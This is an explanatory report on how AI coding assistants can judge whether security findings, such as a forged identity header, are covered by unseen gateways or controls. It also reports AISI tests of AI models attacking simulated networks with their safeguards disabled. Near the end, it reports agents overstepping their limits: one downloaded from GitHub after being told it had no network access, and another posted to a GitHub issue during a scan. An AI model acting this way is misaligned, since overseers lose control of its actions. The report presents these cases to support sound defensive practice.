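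An engineer who tested one of these firewalls with an ordinary attack would have seen the attack blocked and might have closed the finding. Stricter parsing removes much of the problem. Akhavani and colleagues built a tool that rejects malformed multipart requests and rewrites valid ones in a standard form. The tool rejected 55 of 63 requests that had bypassed a firewall and rewrote the other 8, which Cloudflare's firewall then blocked. But the researchers acknowledge that firewall makers may have to accept irregular requests for compatibility.

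A control can also fail when another component changes a value after the control has correctly checked it. Some websites check an address given in a link against a list of permitted sites, then redirect the user to it. In Express, a JavaScript web framework, the redirect function encoded the address after this check. According to *CVE-2024-29041 Detail*, an entry in the US National Vulnerability Database, a malformed address could therefore get past even a properly implemented list and send the user to another site. The entry rates the flaw 6.1, or medium.

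OpenAI's *Why Codex Security Doesn’t Include a SAST Report* (2026) uses the Express flaw to argue that a tool should test whether a check still guarantees what the system relies on, not just whether the check exists. OpenAI is promoting its own product, but the argument is sound and also applies to gateways. If a gateway checks an invoice number and the application later decodes it, the value that reaches the database may differ from the one the gateway approved.

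### A control that later disappears

Suppose the company moves the invoice service to a new cloud platform. The new gateway checks each user's login and adds its own identity header, but it also passes `X-User-Id` along because nobody told the platform team to delete it. A finding that was wrong before the move can now be right, even though the handler's code hasn't changed and its tests still pass.

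Until Vercel fixed the Next.js flaw, an application's exposure depended on where it ran. Vercel found that the flaw affected applications on a company's own servers but not those on Vercel, Netlify or Cloudflare Workers, because these platforms handled routing in a separate system. Vercel calls its own platform "incidentally invulnerable". A company that moved an unpatched application from Vercel to its own server could have made the flaw exploitable without changing the code.

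Accidental protection is less durable than deliberate protection because the people who run the system don't know that anyone depends on the protection. The platform team can keep the header rule during a migration if it knows that the invoice service needs it, but otherwise it might delete the rule as clutter. Deliberate controls also need checking. iTnews' *UK cyber security agency warns of AI-driven 'patch wave'* reports that Australia's cyber intelligence agency recommends regularly reviewing and validating core security controls.

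### Why "internal only" protects less after a break-in

An attacker may be able to reach a service even if it is "internal only", a reason engineers often give for dismissing a finding. An attacker who steals an employee's password or takes over another server has a foothold, meaning control of a machine or account inside the network. They may then be able to send the invoice handler a forged header, just as any internal program could.

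A network rule that lets only the gateway connect to the handler protects it more than an "internal only" rule, although both keep out the public internet. With the narrower rule, an attacker who controls the company's print server still can't reach the handler.

AISI's tests suggest that AI models are getting better at using a foothold. In one simulation, The Last Ones, the attacker starts with access to a corporate network and attempts a 32-step attack that AISI estimates would take a person 20 hours. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that the model completed the attack in 3 of 10 attempts in April 2026. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that a newer version completed it in 6 of 10, and completed a second simulation, Cooling Tower, in 3 of 10. Both simulations used small networks with no active defenders.

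Zero Energy was much harder, with stronger controls and no route planted by AISI for the attacker to find. In December 2026, AISI announced that GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra had taken over the target in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol had failed every time. According to Help Net Security, GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168.

The result has important limits because AISI had disabled the models' safeguards and one of Windows' main password protections, and no human team was watching for attacks. The router error had also given the models a better starting position than AISI intended. In Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*, Peter Haigh, an NCSC technology chief, warned against treating the result as proof that AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation, but he also said the simulated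 network may be more secure than many real ones. AISI considers the results "a floor, not a ceiling", as The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) reports.

None of these simulations measured how often attackers get into real companies. Still, if moving between internal machines becomes easier, a control that only keeps outsiders away justifies a smaller reduction in a finding's severity.

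### The case for fixing covered code

Engineers who want to fix the invoice handler even though the gateway protects it usually appeal to defence in depth, the practice of using several protections so that the failure of one doesn't expose the system. The handler could verify a signed statement of the user's identity instead of trusting a plain header:

```python
def get_invoices(request):
    identity = verify_identity(request.headers["X-Signed-Identity"])
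    return database.invoices_for(identity.user_id)
```

Here, `verify_identity` raises an error unless the login service signed the statement recently and for this application. If someone opens a second route, forgets to strip a header, exposes an internal port or moves the service, the function still rejects a forged identity. Without the time limit, an attacker who copied a valid statement could keep using it.

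The second protection must still work when the first fails. If the developers instead had the handler require another plain header, `X-Gateway-Verified: true`, an attacker who bypassed the gateway could forge both, so the extra check would add almost nothing.

Zero trust leads to a similar recommendation. Under NIST's 2020 zero trust architecture, a request is not trusted merely because it comes from inside the company's network. The invoice handler would need evidence of the user's identity even when the request came from the next server. But NIST's designs allow a gateway to check this evidence instead of every function, provided that the area behind the gateway, where programs trust one another, is as small as possible. A gateway directly in front of the invoice service meets that condition much better than one at the edge of the company's network.

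Developers also reuse code. Someone might copy the invoice handler into a service for business partners that has no gateway, or publish it as part of a library. The original finding, closed as "blocked by gateway", would probably not accompany the code.

In *Protection against Next.js CVE-2025-29927*, Vercel's head of security, Aaron Brown, told the company's customers that they were not affected but still recommended installing the fixed version. For most of them, the update took little work and removed their dependence on the platform's accidental protection.

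### The case for leaving it alone

Engineering time is limited, so spending two days on a flaw that nobody can exploit delays work on exploitable ones. Werrett writes that when teams treat every weakness as urgent, backlogs fill with issues that have no practical effect, developers stop trusting the tools, and the security team loses credibility when it asks for help. Developers who have investigated many harmless "critical" alerts may read later ones less carefully.

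A fix can also break working code. Suppose a nightly billing job calls the invoice handler directly and sends a plain `X-User-Id`. If the handler starts requiring a signed identity, the job fails and customers don't receive their bills. The developer who made the change may not know about the job, because it lives in another repository. An assistant can propose a harmful fix like this because it lacks the same kind of context that would have shown the reported weakness to be harmless.

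OAuth2 Proxy's maintainers seem to have anticipated this problem. Their fix removes every spelling of a protected header by default, but according to OSV, they added a setting for people who have a reason to keep a similar-looking one. Without it, those people would have had to choose between a broken application and an unpatched proxy. The Express fix may also have needed more than one attempt, since NVD lists versions before 4.19.0 as affected but gives 4.19.2 as the fixed version.

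Much of the disagreement is about timing. Even Werrett wants the Host header weakness fixed, and he is most enthusiastic about assistants that suggest small protective fixes while a developer is already working on the file, so that nobody has to create a ticket or interrupt other work. iTnews reports that the NCSC advises patching technology at the edge of the network first, then working inwards. Internal systems still get their updates, but only after the systems that attackers can reach directly.

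### Weighing the cost, the control and the harm

Whether a covered weakness is worth fixing depends on what the fix costs, how durable the control is, and how much harm would follow if the control failed. Assuming that the fix removes the whole risk, it pays for itself when

*F* + *B* < *p* × *a* × *H*

where *F* is the cost of writing and testing the fix, *B* is the expected cost of anything it breaks, *p* is the probability that the control fails while the code is in use, *a* is the probability that an attacker then exploits the weakness before the company notices, and *H* is the harm. The table uses invented figures.

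| Covered weakness | Cost of fix, *F* + *B* | *p* | *a* | *H* | Expected loss avoided |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invoice handler accepts a forged identity | $3,000 | 10% | 20% | $2,000,000 | $40,000 |
| Same weakness in an old system that needs a rewrite | $300,000 | 10% | 20% | $2,000,000 | $40,000 |
| Another site can display a public help page in a frame | $500 | 10% | 5% | $2,000 | $10 |

The company should fix the invoice handler, but if it also has an exploitable flaw that costs the same to fix and could do the same harm, it should fix that flaw first. No control blocks the exploitable flaw, so *p* is 100% and the expected loss is $400,000. Fixing it therefore prevents ten times as much expected loss as fixing the invoice handler. The help page can wait until someone is changing it for another reason.

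Nobody knows *p* precisely, but the decision often doesn't depend on the exact figure. If the chance of the gateway failing were between 1% and 30%, the expected loss would be between $4,000 and $120,000. At every point in that range, the $3,000 fix would be worthwhile and the $300,000 rewrite would not. A company that could not survive a $2 million loss should be more cautious than this calculation suggests, because the expected loss doesn't include the added harm of going out of business.

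The estimates also need updating. A planned migration raises *p*. Better AI attackers may raise *a* because they can exploit an opening sooner. They may also raise *p* if the control depends on keeping attackers out of the internal network. An AI coding assistant may lower *F* by writing the fix in minutes, but *B* falls only if someone also checks which other programs depend on the old behaviour.

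For the old system, the company can strengthen the control instead. It could let only the gateway connect to the system and automatically test every route with a forged header after each deployment. If these measures reduced *p* from 10% to 1%, the expected loss would fall from $40,000 to $4,000, so the company could justify spending up to $36,000 on them. The gateway would then be a compensating control, an outside control that an organisation formally relies on instead of fixing a weakness.

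Official advice sometimes recommends an outside control as a stopgap. For companies that could not install the Next.js fix, INCIBE repeats the recommendation to block outside requests containing the internal header before they reach the application. The block would have to cover every route to the application and stay in place until the company installed the update.

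## How can an assistant find out what protects the code?

An assistant can look for the invoice handler's protections in seven places. Some are files it can open in seconds, while the last is a test of the production system, which needs permission. No single source covers every case, because the fact that settles whether the handler is protected may be in the same repository, in another repository, or only in live settings and people's knowledge.

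| Source of evidence | Where the fact may lie | What to check for the invoice handler | What it cannot show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rest of the repository | Same repository | Code that overwrites `X-User-Id` before the handler runs | Anything in front of the application |
| Infrastructure files | Same repository or another | Gateway rules and network policies | Whether production matches the files |
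| Other repositories | Other repositories | The platform team's gateway configuration | Changes that someone made by hand |
| Threat models and security policies | People's knowledge, once someone writes it down | Whether the service trusts the header, and why | Whether the description is still true |
| Question to the developer | People's knowledge | Whether any route avoids the gateway | Facts the developer doesn't know |
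| Sandbox test | A copy of the system | Whether a forged header returns invoices | What production would do with the same request |
| Authorised test of production | Live settings | Whether a forged header works from a chosen starting point | Other routes and later changes |

### The rest of the repository

The assistant should first search for every use of the header. In Django, searching only for `X-User-Id` can miss relevant code, because Django also stores the header as `HTTP_X_USER_ID`. The `MIDDLEWARE` setting in `settings.py` lists the middleware that runs before every handler, and `urls.py` shows which addresses lead to this one. If a middleware file verifies a login token and overwrites the header, the assistant can withdraw the finding without asking anyone. If there is no such file, something elsewhere may still protect the handler.

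Telling an assistant what a project's own functions do can make this kind of search more reliable. Codex and Claude Code became more reliable when Li and colleagues told them which functions allocate and release memory. With the same facts, CodeQL found 28 of the 50 known leaks instead of 3, and RepoAudit, a specialised detector built on a language model, found 24 instead of none. RepoAudit used the same model as Codex but still missed 26 leaks, mainly because it extracted incomplete paths through the code or could not process them. The experiment measured missed flaws, so it doesn't show that similar facts about login checks would prevent false alarms.

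In *Reducing False Positives in Static Bug Detection with LLMs*, Du, Feng and colleagues (2026) tested how well four models could identify false alarms from a code scanner built by Tencent, a Chinese technology company. They used 433 alarms, of which Tencent's reviewers had judged 328 false and 105 real. With a basic prompt, the models dismissed between 26% and 52% of the false alarms. The researchers then tried LLM4PFA, which uses conventional program analysis to work out the conditions under which the program would reach the flaw, and has the model check whether those conditions can occur. With LLM4PFA, the models dismissed 94% to 98% of the false alarms.

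They also dismissed 12% to 25% of the real bugs, which is a lot if a missed bug could let an attacker in. Checking each alarm cost at most 12 cents and took less than two minutes, compared with 10 to 20 minutes for human reviewers, according to interviews with five employees.

All the alarms concerned null pointers, out-of-bounds memory access, or division by zero. Du and colleagues also left out alarms whose surrounding code was missing or unavailable, and those that reviewers could not settle. The results therefore apply to alarms that people could resolve from the code, not to findings such as an invoice finding that depends on a gateway in another repository.

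### Infrastructure files

Many teams describe their servers and networks in text files. Terraform is a tool that creates cloud resources from such files, while Kubernetes manifests specify which containers to run and how they connect. If the gateway is an nginx server, its configuration might contain these lines:

```nginx
location /invoices/ {
    auth_request /verify-login;
    auth_request_set $user $upstream_http_x_verified_user;
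    proxy_set_header X-User-Id $user;
    proxy_pass http://invoice-service:8080;
}
```

nginx sends each request to a login check, then replaces the client's `X-User-Id` with the identity that the check returned. But the assistant can't stop reading here, because another `location` block might forward requests to the same service without these lines. It also matters where the header rule is. Suppose an administrator puts it in the settings for the whole site, and someone later adds a `proxy_set_header` line for a different header to one `location` block. nginx then ignores the site-wide header rules in that block and passes the client's `X-User-Id` through.

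A Kubernetes network policy that admits only the gateway would block direct connections to the handler. However, Kubernetes combines all the policies that apply to a container, so a second policy may admit other programs. The policies also have no effect unless the cluster's network software enforces them.

If the assistant has access to the cloud account, it can run `terraform plan`, which compares the files with the live resources that Terraform manages and lists the differences. The comparison can still miss a separate gateway that someone created by hand.

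Shaikh (2026), in *Does Runtime Topology Context Improve LLM-Generated Kubernetes Security Patches?*, tested whether models write better fixes when given a description of the infrastructure, but did not measure false alarms. The experiment used a simulated healthcare system with 31 misconfigurations. Four models proposed a fix for each one, first with only the scanner's report and the service's settings, and then with added details of the live system, such as which services call each other.

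| Misconfigurations | Correct fixes without the description | Correct fixes with it |
|---|---|---|
| 25 whose fix depends on the rest of the system | 11 of 99 | 78 of 100 |
| 6 whose fix doesn't | 23 of 24 | 23 of 24 |

For example, a scanner may report that a service has no limits on its outgoing connections. A standard fix blocks them all, including connections to programs the service needs. The models got 19 of the 20 network fixes right with the description and none without it.

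Much of this gain follows from the design of the test, in which a fix usually counted as correct only if it contained a specific value, such as the name of a connected service, that the shorter prompt left out. The description made results worse in one category, where several models used a software version identifier from it to change which program a service ran, and correct fixes fell from 8 of 8 to 5 of 8.

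By default, Shaikh's tool builds its map of connections from five minutes of traffic. A nightly billing job that calls the invoice handler would probably be missing from the map, so an assistant might wrongly conclude that only the gateway uses the handler. Models can also fail to use information they have. In AWS's benchmark, they ignored network policies right next to the code.

### Other repositories

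To find the platform team's repository, the assistant can start with the invoice service's deployment files, which may name the gateway. A search for `X-User-Id` across all the company's code might find the rule directly.

Someone also has to give the assistant access. According to *Claude Security*, Anthropic's product page for its vulnerability scanner, the tool accesses only the repository a customer invites it into. This reduces the damage the tool could do, but also prevents it from reading a gateway rule in another repository.

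Even with access, agents make mistakes when they combine evidence from several projects. *VEX-Bench* (Shi, Tsien and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 75 cases, drawn from 35 open-source projects, in which a project used a library with a known vulnerability. The agents had to look up the vulnerability, find where the project used the library, and decide whether the project was affected. Human experts, who needed about half an hour per case, had judged the project unaffected in 53 cases. In 38 of these, the project never reached the vulnerable code. In the other 15, it was safe for reasons such as its configuration, its environment, or the absence of the vulnerable code.

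| | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Correct verdicts | 88% | 89% |
| Affected cases correctly identified | 88% | 73% |
| "Affected" verdicts that were correct | 76% | 89% |
| Correct verdict and, for unaffected cases, correct reason | 76% | 78% |

An agent that always answered "not affected" would have been right 71% of the time, so the first row is less impressive than it looks. GPT-5.5 raised fewer false alarms but wrongly cleared the project in about a quarter of the affected cases. Both models also sometimes gave the wrong reason for a correct verdict. The reason matters because a configuration change could expose a project that relies on its configuration for protection, but not one that never calls the vulnerable code.

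The agents could search the web for information about each library. A company's gateway rules are usually private, so an assistant without access to the right repository could not find them that way.

### Written threat models and security policies

A threat model can record facts that the code doesn't contain. Anthropic recommends keeping it in a file called `THREAT_MODEL.md` next to the code. For the invoice service, the file might include this entry:

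```markdown
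## Invoice service
- Trusts `X-User-Id`. The gateway deletes the client's value
  and writes the identity from the verified login.
- Only the gateway and the nightly billing job can connect.
- Rules: platform repository, `gateway/nginx.conf`
- Last tested in production: 14 September 2026
```

The assistant can learn from the entry which file to read next and when the last test was run, but the entry doesn't prove that the rules still work.

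Anthropic suggests having an AI model draft the threat model from the architecture documents, the code's history and past vulnerabilities. Someone who knows the system well then answers the AI model's questions, and can correct the draft instead of starting from nothing. Anthropic also advises teams to consider the security policies that many open-source projects publish, since these explain which inputs a library's users are expected to check.

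One team told Anthropic that, where the threat model was well defined, the model's findings were exploitable 90% of the time. Anthropic doesn't name the team or say how many findings the rate is based on. Systems with good documentation may differ in other ways, so the documentation may not fully explain the high rate.

### A question to the developer

Some facts are in neither code nor documents, and the quickest way to learn them is to ask. "Is this service behind a gateway?" is a poor question for the invoice finding, because a gateway might forward the header unchanged or leave another route open. This question covers both possibilities:

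> In production, can any client or internal service send a request to `get_invoices` with an `X-User-Id` value of its own choosing?

If the answer is yes, the finding is probably right. If the developer answers "only the billing job, which we trust", the assistant should ask where the rule that enforces this is and read it. If the developer doesn't know, the platform team probably does.

Asking someone takes up their time, so the assistant should first search the files it can read. It should also group findings that depend on the same fact. If 30 handlers trust the same header, one answer about the gateway may resolve most of the findings, though the assistant still has to check which handlers the gateway covers.

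### How three current systems gather evidence

OpenAI's Codex Security combines a written threat model with sandbox tests. OpenAI describes four stages:

1. The system summarises the repository's architecture and entry points, then drafts a threat model that the customer can edit.
2. It searches the repository's history and newly merged changes for likely vulnerabilities.
3. It tries to reproduce each likely vulnerability in a sandbox and saves the commands, output and test results as evidence.
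4. It proposes a patch for a person to review.

The draft threat model comes from the repository, so it will probably leave out a gateway whose rules are stored elsewhere until someone adds it. OpenAI also says that when a customer changes a finding's severity, Codex Security can use the correction to refine the threat model for later scans. This would help if a developer correctly explained that the gateway replaces the header, but a mistaken explanation could lead later scans to rate other findings too low for the same reason.

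OpenAI reports that, during the product's beta test, the rate of findings with exaggerated severity fell by more than 90% and false positive rates fell by more than 50%. It doesn't define a false positive or give the starting rates, so the second figure could mean a drop from 60% to 29% or from 10% to 4%. OpenAI also changed several things during the beta, including how customers supply context, so the figures don't show how much the threat model or the sandbox contributed.

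According to Anthropic, Claude Security traces data across files and then re-examines each finding to prove or disprove it. It removes the findings it judges false, rates the rest for severity and confidence, and suggests patches. The product page doesn't give an error rate to compare with Semgrep's benchmark results.

Anthropic's guide for security teams describes a similar second check. A separate agent receives the code and either the written finding or the proof of concept. It doesn't see the first agent's reasoning, because it might simply agree with that reasoning. The second agent assumes that the finding is false and looks for protections the first agent missed. Anthropic says this roughly halved the rate of non-exploitable findings across the teams it worked with, though this figure is also self-reported. Neither agent can find the gateway if both see only the invoice service's repository.

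Red Hat, a software company, developed SastAI with NVIDIA to review alerts from conventional code scanners. Red Hat says an AI agent examines the source code, general information about the type of weakness, and existing security reports. Red Hat and IBM Research then used a language model to extract recurring patterns from about 8,000 findings that analysts had already judged and the reasons they gave. For each new alert, the system gives the agent only the patterns that fit that type of problem.

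This lets the agent reuse explanations that experts have already written. Red Hat reports an average improvement of about 10% "in common metrics" over the earlier version, but it doesn't name the metrics or say whether it means percentage points. It tested the patterns on packages kept out of the training data, which makes simple memorisation less likely. The patterns helped more capable models less.

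Red Hat describes the patterns as recurring code logic, though they could include deployment facts if the analysts had mentioned any. An assistant also can't infer from one system's pattern that another system has the same gateway.

### What a sandbox test proves

A working attack in a sandbox is good evidence that the code contains the weakness. In *Using LLMs to Adjudicate Static-Analysis Alerts with Error Reduction Techniques*, Klieber, Svoboda and colleagues (2026) had a model write programs to trigger the flaws that code scanners had reported. An additional validity check rejected every program aimed at a false alarm. The experiment didn't test whether anything outside the code would block an attack.

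Anthropic reports that false positive rates fell to near zero when teams required the second agent to build a working proof of concept. One team counted a finding as real only if the attack ran on its test system. The invoice attack would still work on a test system without the gateway, so a near-zero rate shows only that the reported attacks work on the test system.

The assistant can make the test more informative by running the gateway in the sandbox with its production configuration. It should send the forged header through the gateway and try every other route that the network rules allow. The result still depends on having the right configuration, and some cloud services are hard to copy.

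An attack can fail because of a bad test setup, even if nothing protects the code. If the test database contains no invoices, the handler returns an empty list whether or not it accepts the forged identity. If the login service is down, every request fails. Before trying the attack, the assistant should log in as a test customer and confirm that it receives that customer's invoices. If this request fails, a failed attack doesn't show whether the code is protected.

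### Checking the deployed system

An assistant can check live settings without attacking anything if the company gives it read-only access. Goldberg and Engelberg (2026) tested this in *Contextualization of Third-Party Cloud Security Findings*, using 9,967 findings that two commercial products had rated high severity in eight production environments. Their agent looked up the settings of each flagged resource, the resources connected to it, and data from other security products, then revised the severity.

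In one example, a firewall setting let any address connect to an administrative port. The agent found that the setting applied only to load balancers that the internet couldn't reach, and lowered the finding's severity from high to medium. It kept the finding because someone inside the network could still connect.

The agent changed the severity of about three in four findings, usually downward, and about half of the deciding evidence lay outside the flagged resource. Separate read-only checks of the live systems confirmed the deciding fact in 99.4% of the cases they could settle. This suggests the agent seldom invented facts, but a true fact can still lead to the wrong severity. Goldberg and Engelberg work for Sola Security, a security company, so an independent test would be useful. The findings concerned cloud settings rather than weaknesses in code, so the results don't show how often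 a gateway invalidates an AI assistant's code finding.

Their agent doesn't treat an empty search result as evidence of safety, because the data may never have been collected. An assistant that searches for a second route to the invoice handler should follow the same rule. If the search finds nothing, there may be no second route, or the assistant may lack access to the account that contains it.

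An authorised attack on production gives the most direct evidence. The company could create two test customers. The assistant would then log in as one and send the other's identity in `X-User-Id`. If the response contains the second customer's invoice, the finding is exploitable. If not, the gateway or something else stopped the attack on that route at that time. The company would have to repeat the test from inside the network to learn whether another internal service can forge the header.

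An assistant should never run such a test without permission. If it used a real customer's identity and the attack worked, it would download that customer's private invoices, which is the harm the finding warns about. Other tests can change data or overload a service. The company's security staff may also be unable to tell the test from a real attack, and in many countries accessing a computer system without authorisation is a crime. A developer who asks for a code review hasn't necessarily given permission to attack production, and may not have the authority to give it.

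Instructions alone don't reliably keep an agent within its limits. In its May 2026 guide, Anthropic describes a team that told a model it had no network access, but the model discovered that it could download from GitHub. Another team saw an agent reply to a GitHub issue during a scan. Anthropic says that neither action was malicious and reports no damage from either, but an agent that can post to a public website unasked could also send a forged request to a production server.

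Anthropic therefore recommends enforcing the limits through the environment. Teams should install everything the test needs, then cut off the sandbox's network access except for a controlled connection to the AI model. They should also keep passwords and cloud keys out of the agent's reach. For an authorised test, they can then open a connection to the one system under test and supply accounts made for that purpose.

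## How should an assistant state a finding that depends on something it cannot see?

An assistant that searches a repository for a login check and finds none should report that it found none in the files it searched, not that no check exists. The check for an invoice handler, for example, may be in a gateway whose rules are in another repository. The assistant should also describe what the code does, name the fact it could not see, and explain what follows from that fact and how someone can check it.

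### When "not found" means "not there"

Logicians and database researchers distinguish two ways to treat missing information. Under the closed-world assumption, anything the records don't contain is false. If a railway timetable lists no train at 3:10, a traveller can conclude that none runs, because the railway lists all its trains. The open-world assumption treats missing information as unknown. If a patient's notes don't mention a penicillin allergy, the doctor still asks, because the patient may have one that nobody recorded.

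An assistant needs both assumptions because it can see a complete list of some controls but not others. Django runs only the middleware in the `MIDDLEWARE` setting, so if nothing on that list changes `X-User-Id`, the assistant can conclude that no middleware does, provided production uses the same settings. The invoice service's repository doesn't list every gateway in front of the service, so if the assistant finds no gateway rule there, it should treat the rule's existence as unknown.

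Developers can make the same mistake when they read a clean scan. Anthropic's documentation for its Claude Security plugin, which runs vulnerability scans inside Claude Code, says that two scans of the same code can produce different findings. A vulnerability missing from one report may appear in the next.

A search is evidence of absence only to the extent that it would have found the thing if it existed. Let *g* be the chance, before the search, that a gateway rule replaces the header, and *d* the chance that the search would find such a rule. If the search finds nothing, then:

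chance that the rule exists anyway = *g*(1 − *d*) / [*g*(1 − *d*) + (1 − *g*)]

The table uses invented values of *d* and assumes that *g* is 70%.

| Where the assistant searched | *d* | Chance that the rule exists anyway |
|---|---|---|
| The invoice service's repository | 5% | 69% |
| That repository and the platform team's, for one spelling of the header | 60% | 48% |
| Both repositories and the live gateway settings, for every spelling | 95% | 10% |

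The first search barely changes the estimate, however carefully the assistant reads each file, because the platform team keeps its rules elsewhere. The assistant can test a search by looking for something it knows exists, such as the gateway rule for another service. If it can't find that rule, not finding the invoice rule is only weak evidence that the invoice rule doesn't exist.

Readers also need to know where the assistant looked. The coverage section of the plugin's report describes what the scan did and did not examine. A separate file records which version of the code it scanned, whether that included uncommitted changes, and how thoroughly it verified the results.

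### The parts of a conditional finding

A conditional finding states a security problem together with the unobserved facts on which its truth depends. For the invoice handler, it has these parts:

| Part | Invoice handler |
|---|---|
| Observed fact | `get_invoices` treats the value of `X-User-Id` as the user's identity and does not verify it |
| Unobserved condition | A client or internal service can send the function a value of its own choosing |
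| Consequence if the condition holds | The sender can read any customer's invoices |
| How to check | Read the gateway's header rules and the network policy, then test them with permission |

A conditional finding is more useful than saying that the handler "may be vulnerable", which is true of almost any code and gives the developer nothing to check. It can also be correct when the handler is safe. Even if a gateway stops clients from choosing the header, it is still true that anyone who could choose it could read other people's invoices.

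The condition stated with a finding has to cover every way the attack could work. "If there is no gateway" leaves out attacks that work despite a gateway. "If an attacker controls the company's servers" is too broad, because it would make nearly every function vulnerable. A finding that depends on a long chain of conditions is also suspect. If it depends on five independent facts, each with a 50% chance of being true, the chance that all five are true is about 3%.

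A missing fact also makes severity harder to rate. Anthropic suggests that a model first answer several questions, including whether an attacker can reach the code, whether the attack needs a login, and how many people it would affect. Otherwise the model may see "SQL injection" and choose "critical" before considering the evidence. As a starting point, Anthropic rates a remote attack with no login requirement and no preconditions as high or critical. One or two preconditions make it medium, and three or more make it low.

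An assistant that applied these rules to the invoice handler might count "the gateway doesn't replace the header" as one precondition and rate the flaw medium. That rating would be wrong whatever the gateway does. The flaw is high or critical if the gateway forwards the header, because the attacker needs nothing else, and it can't be exploited if the gateway replaces the header on every route. Anthropic's examples of preconditions include both obstacles an attacker must overcome, such as a narrow time window, and deployment facts, such as a feature flag. When an assistant doesn't know a deployment fact, it should give a severity for each possibility.

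### Finding the condition in the developer's assumptions

To write a conditional finding, an assistant has to work out which unseen fact the finding depends on. *LLM-based Code Auditing by Inferring and Evaluating Developer Assumptions* (Liu and Böhme, October 2026) describes a method called CREED that looks for what the developer must have believed when writing the code. An earlier study by Risse and colleagues, including Böhme, found that in almost all cases it is impossible to tell from a function alone whether it is vulnerable. CREED still examines one function at a time, but it reports the conditions under which the function would be vulnerable.

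CREED uses one prompt, which takes the model through these steps:

1. Identify what the function does, from individual operations to its overall purpose.
2. Infer what the developer believed when writing each part.
3. Judge whether each belief is reasonable by normal security standards.
4. Work out the conditions under which the belief would be false.
5. Report the potential vulnerabilities that follow.

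A login function in the study, from the open-source project PolarLearn, hashes the password only if the account exists, so it may take longer to respond for a real account. An attacker who measures the response times can tell which email addresses have accounts. The developer probably believed the function prevented this, because it returns the same error for an unknown address as for a wrong password, which is a common precaution. CREED was the only method in the study to find this flaw.

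Another function cancels a payment in PublicCMS, a content management system, after checking that the payment belongs to the same site as the request. The developer seems to have believed this check was enough authorisation, but it lets one user of the site cancel another's payment. Liu and Böhme argue that any code relying on an unreasonable belief like this is vulnerable, whatever the surrounding code does. That seems too strong, because no user could exploit the function if every caller had already checked who owned the payment.

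The developer of the invoice handler probably believed that only a trusted component can set `X-User-Id`. That is reasonable, since many gateways work this way, but it is false if a client can reach the handler directly or if the gateway forwards the client's value. The assistant should ask whether either is the case.

### How well CREED worked

Researchers usually score a vulnerability detector by whether it correctly labels each function as vulnerable or safe. This doesn't work for conditional findings, so Liu and Böhme compared each finding's explanation with a known vulnerability's public description, the developers' fix, and their message about the fix. A finding counted as a match only if its explanation was consistent with that evidence on the root cause and the conditions for an attack.

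The researchers tested 50 vulnerable functions from 45 projects, with vulnerabilities disclosed between September 2025 and March 2026. Every method ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6. GPT-5.4 compared the explanations, and the researchers checked every match it accepted.

| Method | Vulnerabilities explained, out of 50 | Findings reported | Findings per explained vulnerability |
|---|---|---|---|
| CREED | 39 | 310 | 7.9 |
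| General prompt, with the model's thinking mode on | 34 | 384 | 11.3 |
| General prompt with step-by-step reasoning | 27 | 141 | 5.2 |
| Several agents that debate each finding | 21 | 69 | 3.3 |

CREED explained 39 vulnerabilities, while RepoAudit, which handles only a few kinds of memory flaw, explained one. CREED's lead over the second-best method comes from five functions, so a larger test might change it. The step that works out when a belief would be false seems to help, since CREED explained 33 vulnerabilities without it.

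The last column makes every method look worse than it is, because it counts all unmatched findings as wrong. Liu and Böhme inspected the first finding that CREED reported for each function, and 37 of the 50 were correct. These included 14 vulnerabilities that the researchers had not been looking for, 11 of which developers had already patched.

In 10 of the 13 wrong findings, CREED described the conditions correctly, but a calling function or a protective function that the code called prevented the attack. In the other three, CREED overlooked a constraint in the function itself. The 10 are false positives if they are reported as showing that the program is vulnerable. Wording such as "vulnerable unless the caller checks this value" would be true, though a developer would still have to check the caller.

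The 74% success rate would probably be lower on ordinary code, because every function in the test contained a known vulnerability. With only 50 findings, the true rate for functions like these could be anywhere from about 60% to 84%. On the other hand, a coding assistant can open the calling function and settle some of these questions itself. The study doesn't show how well the method identifies conditions that involve gateways or network rules.

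CREED also had trouble with application-specific rules. In one program, users who may not download a file should not be able to share it either, but general security practice doesn't include that rule. In another case, CREED listed many dangerous inputs but missed the one that worked, which shows that a long list of conditions can look complete when it isn't. Liu and Böhme conclude that better results depend on giving the model the application's security policy and trust model.

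### The invoice handler in numbers

Suppose an assistant has seen only the invoice handler and makes these estimates, which are purely illustrative:

- It has read the code correctly with probability 0.95.
- A gateway replaces the header with probability 0.7.
- If there is such a gateway, no other route leads to the handler with probability 0.8.

The gateway protects the handler only if it replaces the header and no other route exists, which has a probability of 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.56. Assuming that the assistant's reading of the code is independent of the deployment, the chance that the handler is exploitable is

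0.95 × (1 − 0.56) ≈ 0.42

If the assistant then sees the gateway rule and confirms that it is live, the 0.7 becomes 1 and the chance falls to 0.95 × (1 − 0.8) = 0.19. The table shows how other discoveries would change the chance.

| What the assistant learns | Chance that the handler is exploitable |
|---|---|
| Nothing beyond the handler's code | 42% |
| A gateway replaces the header | 19% |
| Every route goes through a gateway, which may or may not replace the header | 29% |
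| No gateway replaces the header | 95% |

The 95% and the 42% measure different things. An assistant that writes "confidence: 95%" beside "anyone can read any customer's invoices" has attached its confidence about the code to a claim about the whole system.

The result depends heavily on the estimated probability that there is a gateway. If that probability were 0.3 instead of 0.7, the chance that the handler is exploitable would be 72%, and at 0.9 it would be 27%. An assistant that knows nothing about the company has no good basis for choosing among these estimates, so it should not present 42% as a measurement. A company can make a better estimate by counting how many of its own services have such a gateway.

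Once the assistant has confirmed the rule, it should check other routes next, because most of the remaining doubt in the calculation is about them. Reading the gateway's configuration again would add little. Even if every route is covered, some risk remains, because the control must also stop the particular attack and stay in place.

### Whether to report it, and how urgently

A finding is worth reporting if the loss it could prevent is greater than the cost of looking into it. In symbols, the assistant should report it when

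*P* × *L* > *T*

where *P* is the chance that the weakness is exploitable, *L* is the expected loss if it is exploitable and nobody fixes it, and *T* is the cost of triage. This leaves out the cost of the fix, which the company pays only if it decides that the code needs one.

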